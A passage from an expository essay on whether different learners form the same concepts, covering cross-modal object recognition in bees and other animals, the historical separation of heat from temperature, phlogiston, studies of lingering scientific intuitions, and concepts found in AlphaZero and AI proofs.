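*Cross-modal sensory transfer*, a commentary on the study, notes that scientists had thought this ability was limited to vertebrates. BBC Science Focus' *When bees can’t see, the humble bumble can make do* lists primates, rats, dolphins and electric fish among the animals that have it. Dolphins can recognize by sight an object they have examined with echoes, and some electric fish can match what they see with what they sense through their own electric fields. People have no electric sense, and only some people, most of them blind, learn to recognize objects by echoes, but these animals use those senses to pick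 out the same solid objects we see and touch.

A pattern learned through one sense does not always transfer to another. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bees that had learned an arrangement of scents, such as a circle or a cross, then favored the same arrangement when they saw it. But when other bumblebees learned patterns of warm and cool spots, they showed no preference for the matching visual patterns.

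### How much evolutionary distance counts for

Galton's problem applies to species as well as languages. People and macaques last shared an ancestor roughly 25 to 30 million years ago, people and pigeons over 300 million years ago, and people and bees well over 500 million years ago. The older the common ancestor, the less two species share by inheritance, and the harder it is to attribute their agreement to shared biology.

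In the earlier calculation, agreement among human communities raised the probability that a category is world-driven only from 50% to 53%. Suppose, for illustration, that a bee also has a 90% chance of sharing a world-driven category, but only a 10% chance of sharing one that reflects human biology. The bee's agreement then raises the probability from 50% to 90%. Training can weaken this evidence. If rewards would lead the bee to share even a category that reflects human biology 85% of the time, its agreement raises the probability only to 51%. The arbitrary categories in the control experiments are therefore important.

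The time since two species diverged is also a rough guide to how much their senses differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes chinchillas that hear a fairly sharp boundary between speech sounds such as "b" and "p", much as people do, although they are only distantly related to us and have no use for the distinction. This is better explained by a similarity in mammals' hearing, which human speech relies on, than by a boundary that exists in the world.

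Bees have compound eyes and tiny brains, so inherited vision can explain very little of their agreement with us. They do share some of our needs, since every animal has to find food and most have to move among solid objects. A mobile robot would have the second need, but a program that only forecast the weather would have neither.

Of the concepts in these experiments, that of a solid object depends least on which senses a learner has. An object's shape affects how it reflects light, how it feels, how it returns an echo and how it distorts an electric field. A learner can therefore detect the shape with any one of these senses, which is close to the redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell require. But a learner may not need a general concept of an object. Some frogs have cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these cells help a frog catch insects whether or not it can recognize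 other objects.

Bees can transfer the concept of sameness from smell to sight, but what counts as the same depends on an animal's senses. Two petals that look identical to a person may differ in ultraviolet, which bees can see, so a bee and a person could both have the concept and still match petals differently.

Trees rank third, mainly for lack of evidence. Pigeons can recognize them by sight after training, in experiments that left out shrubs, but those experiments did not test whether an animal that had learned to do so could also recognize trees by echo or smell. A trunk is a large solid object, so sonar like a dolphin's should detect it easily, but detection alone would not be enough to group an oak with a pine and exclude a telephone pole.

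Color categories are the least likely to be shared across different kinds of learners. Touch and echoes carry no information about hue, and even macaques, whose eyes are almost like ours, showed no sign of sharing the human categories. A machine with an ordinary color camera could measure every hue that people can name, but that alone would not lead it to divide them where English does.

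## Heat, temperature and other concepts that science revised

Instruments give people something like new senses, so the history of science shows what can happen to a concept when its users start to observe more. Heat is a well-documented case. A warm bath can melt far more ice than a cup of boiling water, although the boiling water is hotter. Temperature measures how hot something is, while the amount of heat it can give off also depends on its mass and what it is made of.

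Carey (1988) explains in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* that heat and temperature combine differently. Amounts of heat add up, so two cups of water hold twice as much heat as one cup at the same temperature. When equal amounts of water are mixed, their temperatures average instead, so a cup at 80°F and a cup at 100°F make two cups at 90°F.

### The Florentine "degree of heat"

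The Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in Florence, studied heat between 1657 and 1667. Wiser and Carey analyzed the group's theory in 1983 and found that it had a single variable, "degree of heat". Carey reports that the phrase sometimes referred to what we call temperature and sometimes to what we call an amount of heat. The Florentines never measured the two separately or asked how one depended on the other.

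*Heat* (Fenby, 1987) describes an experiment that shows how people could confuse heat with temperature. In 1667 the group wanted to know "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", so they added molten tin to water and measured how much the water warmed. But twice as much tin at the same temperature would have warmed the water considerably more. Nobody could work out the tin's temperature from this experiment without distinguishing heat from temperature, because the calculation has to correct for the quantities of tin and water, how much heat each takes up, and the heat that tin releases as it solidifies.

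The Florentines' use of a single term does not prove that they had a single concept. Carey also considers that they might have lacked one of the concepts, or had both but believed that the two quantities always rose and fell together, in which case they could have used one as a stand-in for the other. Wiser and Carey decided between these possibilities by examining how the group used the term in its explanations. That is a reasonable method, though people who were sure that the two quantities never diverged would also have had little reason to measure them separately. For prediction, the difference hardly matters, because the Florentines would have gone wrong in the same situations either way.

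### What a single quantity could not predict

A single quantity can stand for both heat and temperature when people compare equal amounts of the same liquid, but not when the substances differ. In the 1720s Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit mixed water with mercury at the suggestion of the Dutch scientist Herman Boerhaave, who concluded from the results that heat spreads through bodies in proportion to their volume. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black later pointed out that, in these results, heat was not distributed in proportion to either volume or density.

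Suppose someone mixes equal volumes of water at 60°F and mercury at 160°F. If the heat needed to warm a liquid by one degree depended only on its volume, the mixture would settle at 110°F, and if it were proportional to density, at about 153°F. Modern values for the two liquids give about 91°F. Mercury needs less than half as much heat as the same volume of water to warm by one degree, so it also releases less heat for each degree it cools. Black called this property a substance's capacity for heat, which a thermometer in the mercury does not measure.

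Melting is even harder to explain with a single quantity. When Black mixed equal weights of boiling water (212°F) and ice (32°F), the mixture settled at 50°F. It should have settled at about 122°F if, as was then accepted, ice at its melting point needed only a tiny bit more heat to turn into water. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees, but the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting the ice must have taken as much heat as would warm the same weight of water by 162 − 18 = 144 degrees.

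Black checked this by hanging equal weights of ice-cold water and ice in a warm room. The water warmed by 14 degrees an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, so melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 140 degrees. The average of his values is within about 2% of the modern one. He called the heat that melts ice without warming it latent heat. While ice melts, the amount of heat in it rises but its temperature stays the same, so a single quantity cannot represent both.

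Physicists have since revised the concept of heat again. Black and his contemporaries assumed that the total amount of heat never changes, but in the mid-nineteenth century scientists replaced this principle with the conservation of energy. In standard textbooks, heat is now energy passing from a hotter thing to a colder one, so strictly speaking a cup of tea contains energy but no heat.

*Entropy and the Experience of Heat* (Fuchs, D'Anna and Corni, 2022) argues that the everyday idea of an amount of heat nevertheless has a modern counterpart in entropy. People think of heat as something that flows in and out of things and that can be produced but not destroyed. A rechargeable battery, for instance, gets warm both when it charges and when it runs down. Entropy behaves this way, but energy does not, since nothing can produce energy. The match is striking, but Fuchs and colleagues already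 knew the modern theory when they looked for intuitions that resemble it. They also describe how cold seems to creep up the legs of someone standing in a stream, which corresponds to no physical quantity.

### Whales, phlogiston and water

Biologists reclassified whales from fish to mammals because whales breathe air, feed their young on milk and descend from land animals. The old category still had a basis. Whales and sharks have similar shapes, for the reasons Kulveit gives, and grouping them may help predict how an animal swims. Classifying by descent also breaks up "fish", because a lungfish is more closely related to a whale than to a trout.

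Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Chemists later abandoned the concept altogether, and modern chemistry recognizes no such substance. Yet the earlier chemists' phrase "dephlogisticated air" could still refer to a real gas, which Carey says we can usually identify as oxygen or oxygen-enriched air.

The concept of water changed much less. Black thought of water as ice united with a quantity of heat, and of steam as water united with more. Chemists now describe all three as H₂O and don't count heat as a component, but they mean the same substance Black did. The scientific concept has not fully replaced the ordinary one, however. People call seawater but not tea "water", even though tea contains a larger share of H₂O.

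### Old ideas that slow down the answer

If learning science replaced people's earlier concepts, the earlier ones should stop affecting their judgments. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in 2012 with 150 undergraduates who had taken about three college courses in science and mathematics. According to Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction*, the students judged 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten areas, such as astronomy, evolution and thermodynamics. Science and intuition agree on half of them, such as "steel is denser than foam", and disagree on the rest, such as "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies".

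The students were less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. They also took almost half a second longer on average, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

An earlier version of the experiment with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, reported in more detail, shows how much the areas differed:

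| Area | Correct when science and intuition agree | Correct when they disagree | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

Guessing would give 50%. Many of these students had therefore probably never learned the scientific view of evolution or mechanics, so their answers in those areas provide little evidence about what happens to an old concept after someone learns a new one.

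Weak learning could also explain the delays elsewhere, if people learn counterintuitive facts less thoroughly. But Scientific American reported that the most accurate students in the 2012 study were especially slow on the conflicting statements, the opposite of what weak learning would produce. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, tested 48 older adults, including ten science professors. The science professors made fewer mistakes than the others, but the conflicting statements still took them 0.46 seconds longer. The delay was 0.82 seconds for humanities professors and 0.72 seconds for people who were not professors. The groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

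Few scientists are experts in all ten areas, so 138 students in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) took a lesson that corrected common misconceptions about the topics in the test. The students became more accurate on the counterintuitive statements but no faster.

Some of the delay may have other causes. People generally take longer to confirm that an unusual member belongs to a category, such as a penguin to the category "bird", and coral is a less typical living thing than a fish. This could also explain why, in another study that Shtulman and Valcarcel describe, Yale biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living. Several statements are also debatable, which would make a careful person hesitate. The researchers scored "fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame consists largely of hot gas. They scored "ice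 has heat" as scientifically true, but a physicist using the textbook definition might disagree. However, fractions produced the longest delay in the earlier experiment, and the statement that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 is not debatable. A real conflict with the habit of reading larger numbers as larger amounts therefore seems likely.

If old ideas do persist, a person may have two concepts of heat and use whichever suits the occasion. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that daily life sustains the older ideas, since a coat feels as if it produces heat and people call it warm. A machine built to share "the human concept of heat" would need both the scientific concept, to work out how much fuel a boiler needs, and the older one, to understand someone who asks it to close the door and keep the cold out.

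### When an old concept carries over

Wentworth and Lorell give conditions that guarantee a concept will survive into a later theory. The old theory must correctly predict two parts of the world, and the new theory must account for everything those parts have in common. The old concept must be a natural latent, meaning it also accounts for what they have in common and can be worked out from either part alone. A scientist could in principle check whether the concept is a natural latent before the new theory exists.

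Temperature passes the test, because it can be measured from either end of a well-stirred bath or either part of a gas alone. Scientists who thought heat was a fluid and those who thought it was the motion of particles disagreed about nearly everything that produced a thermometer's reading, but both had to explain the reading.

The amount of heat fails the same test, because one cannot tell from a cupful of bathwater how big the bath is. Heat does much better if the two parts are moments in time instead of places. Suppose Black's boiling water and ice are in a sealed, perfectly insulated vessel. The temperatures change, but the total energy is the same at the start and at the end, and one could calculate it from either state. Once the contents have settled, one can learn almost nothing about the starting state from the end state except the energy and the amount of water. Wentworth and Lorell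 expect natural latents wherever one component of a system stays fixed while the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

Temperature is thus natural across space, and energy is natural across time. "Degree of heat" was natural in neither sense, because it meant temperature in some experiments and energy in others. The guarantee covers it only where temperature and energy rise and fall together, as they do when someone warms a fixed quantity of water that neither freezes nor boils. The Florentines' predictions were good in those same cases.

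The result for phlogiston is mixed, because modern chemistry kept the quality of air that the theory described but dropped the substance that was supposed to explain it. Suppose a chemist in the 1770s divides a jar of air into two samples, burns a candle in one and puts a mouse in the other. If the air is rich in oxygen, the candle burns longer and the mouse survives longer. Each sample therefore shows roughly how "dephlogisticated" the air was, which a modern chemist can translate as its oxygen content. But the theory also held that a metal loses phlogiston when it burns, which predicts that the metal gets lighter. It actually gets heavier, and because the prediction fails, the guarantee does too.

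The philosopher Thomas Kuhn would not have accepted even the successful half as a translation. As Carey explains his view, a modern reader can replace "dephlogisticated" with "oxygen" in one sentence and "oxygen-enriched" in the next, but the text becomes disjointed. Joseph Priestley used one word because he thought that all dephlogisticated substances shared an essential property, which the replacements don't convey. Historians can still understand him by learning his language as a child or an anthropologist would. A learner with a better theory could presumably learn our concepts this way too, but it would then have two sets of concepts rather than a single set that matches ours.

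### Two readings of discarded concepts

This history may be a warning against treating wide agreement as proof that a concept is correct. People in many places thought that the sun goes around a motionless earth, and they gave up the idea only after centuries of careful observation. They may have agreed only because they all watched the sky from the ground with the same kind of eyes. The undivided concept of heat may have lasted for a similar reason, since hardly anyone had occasion to mix mercury with water and measure the result.

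The history also supports the more hopeful view that old concepts survive as approximations. "Sunrise" still predicts when it will get light. Someone who knows the temperature, mass and material of every object in a kitchen can work out which ones a person will call hot, and where a person without a thermometer will be misled. But knowing which objects are called hot is not enough to work out their temperature, mass and material. Translation therefore tends to run from the better theory to the worse one, much as Alice can be sure that her natural latent is a function of Bob's without being able to reconstruct his.

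The warning is about whether another learner would form our concept unprompted, while the hopeful reading is about whether it could understand us. The example of heat gives little reason to expect a learner to form the undivided concept on its own. The learner is much more likely to be able to understand us, provided it has some reason to model what people notice.

### Learners that know more than people

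Misunderstandings could still be hard to detect. Carey describes a four-year-old who told his mother that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats, just as an adult would. When she asked whether worms have baby worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. To him a baby was a small, helpless creature that needed a bigger one to look after it, and a small worm can do everything a big worm can. Without the question about worms, neither would have noticed that they meant different things. A person checking whether a machine shares a concept faces the same difficulty, and may not know which question to ask if the machine knows more than they do.

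Chess offers a way to study concepts that go beyond human ones. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that human games did not seem to contain, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

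This is encouraging for translation, since experts apparently learned something from a machine that had never learned from people. Only four players took part, though, and practice may account for some of their gain. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn, which made it more likely that people could learn them too, so the result does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn. And AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a board, rules and a goal, while a robot and a cook in a kitchen may not have that much in common.

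AI systems now prove major theorems in mathematics, but a correct proof need not contain a new concept, because it may combine familiar ones in an order nobody had tried. Checking a proof by computer does not settle whether it contains a new concept either. For a checked proof to answer a question mathematicians asked, the theorem has to be stated in terms they have defined. An AI system can introduce new definitions along the way, but the checker accepts them only if they reduce, step by step, to definitions and rules it already has.

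In that sense, every concept in a checked proof can be translated from the start. But the translation may be as useless as translating "warm" into a list of every molecule's speed. A better sign that an AI proof contains a new concept would be that mathematicians, or other AI systems that had never seen the concept's definition, needed that definition for unrelated problems. If independently trained systems kept introducing the same definition, that would be evidence that they had converged on a concept people had missed, though if they had all learned from the same human textbooks, they might just be taking the same next step.
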